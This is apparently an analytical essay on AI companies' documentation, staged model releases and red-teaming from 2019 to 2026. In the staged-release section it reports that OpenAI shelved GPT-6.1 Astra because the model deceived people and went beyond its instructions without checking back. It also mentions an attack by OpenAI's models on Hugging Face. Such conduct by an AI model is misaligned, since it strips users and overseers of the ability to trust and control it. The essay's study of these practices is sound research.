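The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored six companies in every edition. Among those six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Over the same period, the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells to businesses, rose from 25 to 66, and Amazon's rose from 12 to 39. Rankings are fairer than raw scores when the questions get harder, because every company faces the same questions, but they still shift when the questions change subject.

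The clearest evidence of decay comes from companies that stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how its reviewers and automated systems caught people misusing the model and when it suspended or banned them. In the o3 system card, the corresponding passage was little more than a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image. OpenAI also named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name one in 2025. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

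The first labs averaged about 41 in both 2023 and 2025, although the 2025 questions were harder. The four later entrants in the table averaged 22.5 in 2025. Imprinting would predict this gap, but the gap also depends partly on which companies prepared reports. None of the four did, and companies that did scored about twice as high on average. However, Anthropic didn't prepare one either, and it outscored Google and OpenAI, which did. On six questions that researchers could answer from public material alone, the companies that prepared reports still did better, by 4.6 points to 3.5.

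Neither money nor nationality explains the ranking. AI21 Labs and Writer, which are far smaller than OpenAI or Google, scored 66 and 72, while xAI, a rich American company, scored less than half as much as DeepSeek. The Index gives less support to the idea that xAI copied the labs it hired from. Wan and colleagues' published match rates between companies imply that Google disclosed 13 of the 14 things xAI disclosed. But Alibaba, which has no such ties to xAI, disclosed 12 of them, and some of the 14 were basics, such as terms of use, that every company published.

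IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. It fits the earlier guess that an industry led by IBM would have produced extensive documentation. Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation. Companies that build a model into their own products take on its risks and want assurances, and IBM advertises its models on that basis. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. IBM also had less reason for secrecy, because it estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and the details of such an inexpensive model are worth little to rivals at the frontier.

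The ranking changes on the questions closest to safety. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclosed far more than OpenAI about how their models are built, as expected of companies that give their models away. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about risks and safeguards. Each of these columns covers only four or five questions, so a single disclosure moves a company's score by 20 points or more. Even so, they are better evidence than the overall score that the first labs kept their safety habits, though Google fits this pattern much less well.

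### Late, thin and missing cards

A model card is most useful on the day a company releases the model, when people are deciding whether and how to use it. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first version of its card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), about three weeks later, on 16 April. In it, Google said that it publishes one technical report for each model family, after general availability, and that a report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon.

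Google's explanation depends on not counting a preview as a release. That is reasonable if only a few testers have access, but the public could already use this preview. Wan and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5 and did not give Google the point for reporting risk tests at the time of release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned that point.

In April 2025, OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card. It said it would not publish a separate one because the model was not at the frontier. This is the same argument about distance from the frontier, applied within a single company. But OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models, and a company can stretch that exemption whenever a card would be inconvenient.

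xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, presented it as the most capable model in the world, and published a card for it only in August. It could hardly claim that the model was too weak to need one.

By 2026, failing to publish a model card was a legal risk as well as an embarrassment, because California now requires large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Cards could still be thin, however. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, is seven pages long and refers the reader to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the model's architecture, training data, hardware, known limitations, acceptable uses and safety policies.

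The section on severe risks is short. Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more generally capable model, and found that it did not reach any of its critical capability levels, the thresholds at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. The company judged that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new abilities of that kind and so was also unlikely to reach them. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, the company ran extra tests in that area and reported that 3.5 Flash remained below the critical level.

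Inferring one model's safety from another's can be sound, because repeating every test on a weaker model would teach the developer little if a stronger model with the same design had passed. But Gemini 3.5 Flash was not simply a weaker model, since Google DeepMind wrote that it "excels at agents and coding". The company judged that this made no difference to severe risks, but gave no scores to support that judgement and none for the extra cyber tests.

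Google has used this kind of inference repeatedly. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on tests of Gemini 3 Pro, and an August 2026 card for audio models relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026). On its *Frontier Safety* web page, Google DeepMind promises the full results of its evaluations in separate reports, but in July 2026 the only report listed was for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the previous November.

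Google's results are also difficult to follow over time. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card gives most automated safety results as changes from Gemini 3 Flash, such as a 3.9-point fall on the text safety test, which Google DeepMind presents as an improvement. A reader cannot tell from this figure how often either model produced harmful text. Google DeepMind had also revised the tests and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those in its earlier cards.

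### Why length is a weak measure

Anthropic's model cards are at the other extreme. The Claude 4 card, published in May 2025, is about 120 pages long, and the Claude Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, is more than 200. Page counts don't measure care, so these figures can't show that Anthropic took about thirty times as much care as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Companies divide the same material differently among documents. Google published its severe-risk tests of Gemini 3 Pro separately in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, which describes how the company identifies dangerous scenarios and states that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. Anthropic puts such material in the system card. A fair comparison would add up everything a company published about a model, counting shared documents only once. Documentation also tends to get longer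 as models become more capable, because a system that can run code for hours needs tests that a chatbot doesn't. Some of the growth in Anthropic's cards therefore reflects stronger models rather than greater openness.

The format can also make documents longer. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had become longer, and attributed much of this to the researchers' instructions, which asked for self-contained answers and gave examples to follow. Companies had also begun to explain why they would not disclose something instead of leaving the answer blank. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting proprietary information for 27 of the 100 questions.

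Whether an outsider could check the results would be a better measure than the number of documents published. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published tests of their models' abilities, but only two released enough code and prompts for others to repeat them. Only IBM did so for its risk tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for gathering test results from many sources, scores reproducibility separately from the completeness of the documentation. This separation is useful because a company can fill in every section of a card with results that nobody else can reproduce.

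How complete a company's documentation appears depends on what researchers decide to count. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives xAI about 80% for its documentation, among the best of 50 models, in the same month that the Index gave the company 14 out of 100. xAI may have improved between Grok 3, which the Index assessed, and the newer Grok 4.1, which the Atlas assessed. But the two projects also measure different things. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risk and uses language models for scoring, whereas the Index devotes a third of its questions to the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. A company that wrote a decent safety section and kept everything else secret could score well on the Atlas and badly on the Index.

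### Form and substance

The form of the model card has persisted and spread. Nearly every popular open-weight model has one, xAI eventually wrote one for Grok 4, and even a company that wanted to publish as little as possible about a minor update produced seven pages. It is harder to tell whether companies kept the form while the substance declined, as the theory of decoupling predicts.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted short documents that let a buyer compare models and see how each performed for different groups of people. Model documentation has mostly not met these aims. Developers on Hugging Face mostly reported averages, the frontier companies share no format, and frontier models rarely come with results on tests of fairness and similar qualities, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

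Reporting on safety testing varies by company. Anthropic added a great deal of material beyond the original template. OpenAI still reported risk tests for its main models, but it dropped details about enforcement and exempted GPT-4.1. Google claimed that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contained more essential information than earlier cards, but six months later it published a card made up largely of references to other documents. Among the six companies scored in every edition of the Index, Meta, which was not one of the first labs, had the largest drop in score.

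A thin model card does not prove that the testing was thin. Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release and written up the results afterwards. That would be a failure to inform the public, but skipping the tests would be far more serious, and the card's publication date doesn't show which happened. Establishing decoupling in the strict sense requires evidence of what staff did, which a published card can't provide.

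When companies defend their silence, they mostly cite competition and security. Google told the Index that publishing exact figures for computing power, together with a model's architecture and a summary of its data, would help rivals and "bad actors" work out its methods. It also warned that details of training data could help people poison the data. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy about how a company builds a model, but much weaker grounds for publishing safety results late or omitting the scores, because a score on a test of harmful replies gives a competitor almost nothing to copy.

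According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies its researchers approached in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Z.ai did not reply. Of the companies that refused, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company selling to businesses. IBM, which also sells to businesses, answered 95 of the 100 questions.

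## Staged release: histories of individual models

Companies write model cards for models they have already decided to release, so the histories of individual models show more about how companies make that decision and who gets access first. Only a few of these histories are well documented, so they can't show how common staged release is. The documented cases record the reasons companies gave, what happened while they waited, and what their rivals did during that time.

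### The norm before GPT-2

OpenAI began with something close to the opposite of staged release. In 2015 it promised openness with code as well as papers, and free collaboration with other institutions. Fortune (2015) reported that the founders seemed concerned that commercial interests ultimately guided companies' AI research, even though companies often published it. Publishing openly was part of how OpenAI, as a non-profit, would differ from those companies.

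The promise lasted a little over two years in that form. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This fits poorly with the simplest version of the founder-effect hypothesis, because openness was in the founding document and gave way first, while caution about releases came later. Even if openness was only a means and the founders' real commitment was to a good outcome for everyone, a commitment that broad predicts very little, because it is compatible with almost any release policy.

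### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had about 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence or two with several fairly coherent paragraphs. AI researchers usually shared their trained models, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

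OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four worries: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment.

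| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | OpenAI's main grounds for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Useful applications and little sign of misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Little more convincing than the previous size, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

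The term "staged release" does not appear in the original announcement, which promised only that OpenAI would discuss its strategy again in six months. OpenAI introduced the term in May, when it released the second model. In November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, described staged release as the process the company had adopted in February. OpenAI may have had the plan privately from the start, or it may have improvised and later described the result as planned, much as later employees can misremember when a company's principles began.

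### What OpenAI found while it waited

OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement that took extensive negotiation. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and asked people whether they believed the results. Among samples the researchers picked for readability, people found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. Samples from the two larger models were found credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for genuine articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the three models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest.

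OpenAI took the small last step, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning was sound for that decision, but it depended on the 774-million-parameter model already being public. Because each stage makes the next look like a small addition, a company that judges only the increment can reach full release through steps that each seem harmless, even if it would have refused to release the full model at once.

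Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and used it to generate propaganda for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts would mislabel 50,000 of every million.

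OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but most lacked the skill to do it. This discussion had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had prompted much of it. They found no malicious code and only a few explicit plans, but warned that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

These findings could mean that staging prevented harm, or that GPT-2 was never dangerous enough for staging to matter. Nobody released a comparable model without warning in February 2019, so there is no comparison case. Solaiman and colleagues expected the process to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills and resources. It therefore had the least effect on skilled, well-resourced attackers, who were their main concern.

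### Critics and copies

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academic researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard disagreed that it was nothing special. He argued that showing something can be done is often the hardest part of developing a technology, and said that ordinary people were stunned by the model.

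Howard then estimated the cost of copying the model. Renting eighty graphics processors for a month would cost around $50,000, and trial and error might double that. He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months, which would give people some time to prepare. But a foreign government planning to influence an election could afford $100,000 far more easily than the volunteers who might build defences. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

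His estimate held up fairly well. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, partly to show how feasible replication was. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large. Others had already released larger models when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". The last few months of the delay therefore served more to test that process than to prevent misuse.

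In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the engineer Chip Huyen said staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent. Cohen objected that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some.

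Other organisations followed the example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that wrote fake news. Hugging Face withheld a large conversational model, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. The practice spread within six months, by imitation and conversation, through a small community of researchers, most of whom had no competing products to sell.

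### A scale of release options

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later moved to Hugging Face. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders release options into six levels of access.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
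| Hosted | Use of the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which their own programs can query the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model's parameters | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The parameters, training data and all other components | BLOOM |

A developer also decides whether to open a model to the public or gate access by approving users one by one. Gating works reasonably well when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can revoke access, but it works badly when users download the model, because an approved user can pass the file on.

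The staged level differs from the other five because it describes a change over time, while they describe the access outsiders have at a given moment. GPT-2, for example, went from mostly closed to downloadable. Each model's record therefore needs to show how far its developer first opened it and whether the developer opened it further later.

Solaiman also traced language models released from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed and limited access became more common after GPT-2. Large companies accounted for most of the closed systems. OpenAI was the most likely to restrict a system without fully closing it, while Google and DeepMind were the most likely to close one. Small organisations founded on openness published the most. The first labs therefore had no common release practice in those years, and any later staged releases by Google were not a return to its own early practice.

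### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek

OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through an interface, or API. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received text back, so OpenAI could watch for abuse, limit each customer's use and cut off offenders. It approved customers individually until late 2021, and it never released the model's parameters. OpenAI said that an API made misuse easier to deal with and that selling access would pay for its research. From then on, the same arrangement protected the public and brought in revenue, so it is much harder to infer a company's motives from its release policy.

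Stability AI tried to combine staging with openness in 2022. It offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the parameters later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began. In February 2023, Meta gave the parameters of its Llama language model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week the parameters were circulating online. Llama was a gated download on Solaiman's scale, and it leaked in the way she had described. That July, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2.

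In January 2025, DeepSeek published the parameters of R1 without restricting who could download them. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 to paying users only about six weeks earlier. R1 also displayed its written reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid most of o1's. R1 is downloadable but not fully open, because DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

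OpenAI was still willing to delay a release despite this kind of competition. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 on the day that Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched its open-weight model Kimi K2. Samaa TV quoted OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that "our bar for an open source model is high". Clark also spoke of wanting to be proud of the model in every respect, so safety may have been only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

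### What an open-weight rival does to a delay

Suppose a lab holds back a model for nine months, and after two months a rival publishes the parameters of a similarly capable one. The lab gives up nine months of sales but keeps the dangerous ability from attackers for only two. For the other seven, attackers can use the rival's model, which nobody monitors and whose safeguards they can remove, so the lab may be restricting mainly honest customers.

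The rival's public model only has to be good enough for the harmful task, so it can be weaker than the withheld model. By the Cornell measure, a model with half of GPT-2's parameters would have been nearly as convincing.

This resembles Weber's coordination game, in which one player's low choice limited what the whole group could earn. The norm also gets harder to maintain as an industry grows. If developers decide independently and each has a 10% chance of publishing such a model, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but a newcomer can still undo a norm that every older company follows.

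In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the effect of one lab's decision often depends on what others publish. They recommended that labs talk to each other more, because OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far along the replication efforts were.

A delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time, for instance to repair software before attackers have a tool that finds the same flaws. It also helps against people who could type a request into a popular chatbot but could not run a large model themselves. And when the danger is that a model will mislead or disobey its own users, withholding it protects them whatever rivals release. The restrictions of 2026 mostly rested on the first and last of these arguments.

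### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about a dozen large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before similar tools became common.

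Anthropic continued to restrict access to Mythos after the first version. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a commentator's article, describes how on 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked. By then, access to Mythos had been selective for almost five months, aside from a government-ordered withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June. GPT-2's staged release ended with everyone having the full model, whereas Anthropic maintained two tiers of customer, an arrangement that can be permanent.

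OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 in the summer for a different reason, a request from the US government, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Complying with a government request is weak evidence about a company's own norms, unless the company would have done the same unasked.

The company's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, had more stages. In August OpenAI paused some work on the model after finding that its hacking skills might reach the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on 3 September that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools,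 it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got Astra that day. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cyber abilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the first stage was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is little time to repair complicated software, so most of the protection must have come from the August delay, the added safeguards and the limits on the strongest abilities.

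On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, the kind of work where such faults do the most damage.

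No customers ever had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so on Solaiman's scale it was fully closed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation and two and a half to seven weeks after its predecessor's planned launch. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that paying individuals, businesses and universities all got access that day, through ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool and its API. The company had returned to a broad launch after two unusually cautious months.

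OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Companies may shelve other models without outsiders noticing, so labs may hold models back more often than the public cases indicate. Those cases may also make the decisions look more principled than they are, if labs mainly publicise the decisions that reflect well on them.

Researchers who commented on the cancellation welcomed the decision but disliked depending on the company to make it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford argued that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it odd that people debated the matter at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

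*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly because auditors picked by a company may fear losing their place if they publish unflattering results. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still picked their own early users, so the testers best placed to criticise Mythos or Astra had access at the developer's discretion.

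### An old practice or a new response

The argument that the labs were reviving an old practice is strongest for Anthropic. Three of the seven people credited in the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to help found the company. Seven years after the announcement, Anthropic withheld a model because other people might misuse it and gave selected partners time to prepare, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Clark had said in 2019 that OpenAI was creating precedents for this kind of decision.

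At OpenAI the link to 2019 is weaker. All seven had left by early 2025, so GPT-2 could have influenced Astra's release only through written procedures or what remaining staff remembered. OpenAI had also opened ChatGPT to the whole public at once in November 2022. Under imprinting, a practice should continue through changed conditions, so one that lapses and returns when a new danger appears fits the theory poorly. Control through the API did continue from 2020 onwards, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep it.

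The dangers in 2026 were new. GPT-2 could write a plausible fake article, while Astra could break into well-protected computer systems. Any company with such a model might restrict it, whatever its founders believed, because a customer's attack on a hospital or bank could bring lawsuits and new laws. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is even easier to explain without a founding norm, because an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Chemical companies had a similar reason to prevent explosions in their own plants, and they did better at that than at cutting pollution.

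Restriction can also be profitable. Selected organisations may pay well for a model that others cannot have, and a company can more easily stop rivals from training on the model's outputs if it knows who its users are. Describing a model as too dangerous to release also attracts attention, as GPT-2's critics pointed out. OpenAI announced Astra's critical rating within hours of Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI was then trying to recover from an embarrassing attack by its own models on Hugging Face and had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. The timing may be a coincidence, but it makes the announcement weaker evidence of pure caution.

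However, commercial interest cannot easily explain everything, because slowing Astra and cancelling GPT-6.1 both delayed products that OpenAI wanted to sell while its competitors were releasing theirs. Those delays lasted weeks, which is significant in this market but far shorter than the nine months for GPT-2, when OpenAI had little to sell.

Internal records would be the most direct way to choose between the explanations. If the people who restricted Mythos and Astra discussed GPT-2 as a precedent, or used procedures descended from its release, that would support inheritance. If they discussed only the test results, the government's wishes and the sales forecast, the resemblance to 2019 would be mostly coincidental. Companies rarely publish such records, so outsiders have to rely on how the companies behave.

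The timing of wider access can help show why a lab restricted a model. A lab waiting for defenders should widen access once they have fixed the flaws the model found, and should be able to report how many they fixed. A lab protecting a commercial advantage would be more likely to widen access when a rival releases a similar model. But a rival's release also removes most of the safety benefit of waiting, so the timing distinguishes the two motives only if defenders finish well before or well after that release.

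The best test will come when a developer with no ties to the GPT-2 team builds a model with comparable hacking abilities. Meta would be a better case than DeepSeek or Alibaba because it is rich and American. If Meta restricted such a model without a government order, the danger alone is probably enough to produce the practice. If it published the parameters or released the model to everyone at once, the case for inheritance would be stronger, though Meta's long habit of giving models away would also partly explain the choice.

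## Red-teaming: records of testing before release

AI companies decide whether to release a model using tests that few outsiders see. Red-teaming is the best known of these tests. The first labs borrowed it from the military and computer security, where people already did it professionally.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" dates from the United States in the 1960s. In Cold War exercises, a red team played the Soviet Union and its allies against a blue team that played the West. In 1984 the US Navy created a red team to stage attacks on its own bases, and in June 1997 the National Security Agency acted as the red team in a five-day Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks.

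Computer security firms sell a narrower version called penetration testing, in which testers try to break into an agreed target and then report how they did it. The client and testers also agree on how much the testers will know beforehand. Some get the system's full design and others little more than the client's name, so tests of the same length can differ greatly. How much access testers get has since become the main dispute over outside testing of AI.

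Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful takes more judgement than telling whether a penetration tester got into a server, and nobody can list everything a user might type. Anthropic dealt with this in 2022 by paying a little over 300 workers to try to draw harmful replies from its models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports 38,961 of these attacks. The workers obtained replies ranging from offensive language to subtler advice that was unethical but not violent.

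Anthropic ran this as an experiment on defences. The workers attacked models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), each in four versions: a plain language model, one instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that discarded its worst replies before answering, and one trained on human ratings of its answers. Only the models trained on human ratings became harder to attack as they grew. The finding applies to attackers like these, who were mostly not specialists and could not have judged whether an answer about a virus was useful. Anthropic also released the attacks and its instructions to workers, hoping the field would develop shared norms, so in this case a first lab was openly trying to establish a practice.

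For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. The Financial Times reported that testing took six months before the release in March 2023. For GPT-4o a year later, OpenAI said it used more than 70 outside experts, and it turned the weaknesses they found into automated tests that it could repeat on later versions.

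### One name for unlike tests

DeepMind had already shown in 2022 that one language model could write the questions used to attack another, so automation is nearly as old as red-teaming of language models. A larger change came when labs began testing whether a model was capable of something dangerous, as well as whether people could make it misbehave. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reviews nine companies' safety practices, lists the tests run on each flagship model up to June 2026 and is the source of most of the recent examples in this table.

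| Kind of test | Example | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended attack by the public | Anthropic's 38,961 attacks, 2022 | Whether specialists would have got further |
| Probing by experts | Nine biology and two chemistry experts with Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Whether eleven people thought of everything |
| Exams and set tasks | 156 questions for GPT-5.5 on laboratory procedures, 2026 | Whether better prompting or tools would raise the score |
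| Trials with and without the model | Novices in a laboratory with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet only | Whether people with more skill gain more |
| Attacks on safeguards | British government testers with OpenAI's filters and monitors | Whether the filters hold against new attacks after release |

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists red-teaming as one of several testing methods, alongside question sets, benchmarks and trials with people. Companies use the word more loosely. For Opus 4.7, the Institute's summary lists the work of the biology and chemistry experts under "expert red-teamings", and a set of 1,507 automatically run software tasks under "frontier red teaming". A reader who sees only that a company red-teamed its model can't tell whether people spent a month talking to it or a program tested it overnight.

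Testing has become more technical and easier to compare with human ability. OpenAI, for example, reported that a strong expert, at the 80th percentile of a group with PhDs, scored 36.4% on the laboratory questions. But testing still requires judgement. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. To decide whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied on a measure of how fast capabilities were growing and on a senior official's impressions from staff and their work, and left the model's task scores out of the decision. Some tests have also become too easy. Anthropic reported that the latest models had solved nearly all of its standard hacking puzzles, as GPT-5.5 had with OpenAI's.

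Trials with people come closest to showing whether a model would help someone do harm. They are also the slowest tests, because they need recruits, a control group and sometimes a laboratory. Anthropic ran them for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. The Institute found no mention of a controlled trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card, and none in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the laboratory trial that included an earlier Gemini model. A company may reasonably skip a trial when a model is only slightly better than the last one, but several slight improvements can add up to a much more capable model that has never been tested this way.

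### Time

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had just days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester of the newer models: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

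The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two more specific complaints. OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on specialised material, to see how dangerous somebody else could make them, but had done so only with older, weaker models. Its safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but for nothing newer. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, which are versions that OpenAI then continued to change. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

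OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models, that automation had made testing more efficient, and that no standard required the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. As The Decoder reports it, OpenAI defended the shorter schedule and did not deny it.

The strength of the defence depends on what the tests look for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw each day. They would have a 13% chance of finding it in a week and a 97% chance in six months. If automation lets them do ten days' work in one, their chance in a week rises to 76%. So automation could make up most of the lost time for flaws that a program can find. It helps much less with work that depends on people, such as assembling specialised data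 or having a biologist read long answers. The Financial Times' sources thought OpenAI had neglected this kind of work.

The six months spent testing GPT-4 are also an imperfect baseline. GPT-4 was a single large step, whereas by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models every few months or weeks, and no company could spend half a year testing each one. Frequent releases give testers more practice with closely related models, but they also mean the next deadline is always near.

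In 2026, OpenAI and Google each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before a release was between two and three weeks. This is hard to compare with the earlier figures for OpenAI, because six months was the length of a whole testing period and "days" was the time some testers had. Together, the figures make it likely that testing time at OpenAI fell between 2023 and 2025, but leave it unclear whether it has recovered. No trend can be identified for the other companies. Publishing the start and end dates of each test would settle the question and reveal very little confidential information.

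Companies have improved at testing the version of a model they release. According to the Institute's grading sheets, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai each released the version they had used in their final round of tests. Google made what it called very minor changes after its final round and acknowledged that the short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had not mentioned them.

Schedule pressure continued, however. Two employees warned OpenAI's executives about weak security months before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The dispute concerned how safely OpenAI ran its tests rather than how long they lasted, though it arose from the same deadline. The Financial Times then reported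 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in the same month. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

### What outsiders can see and publish

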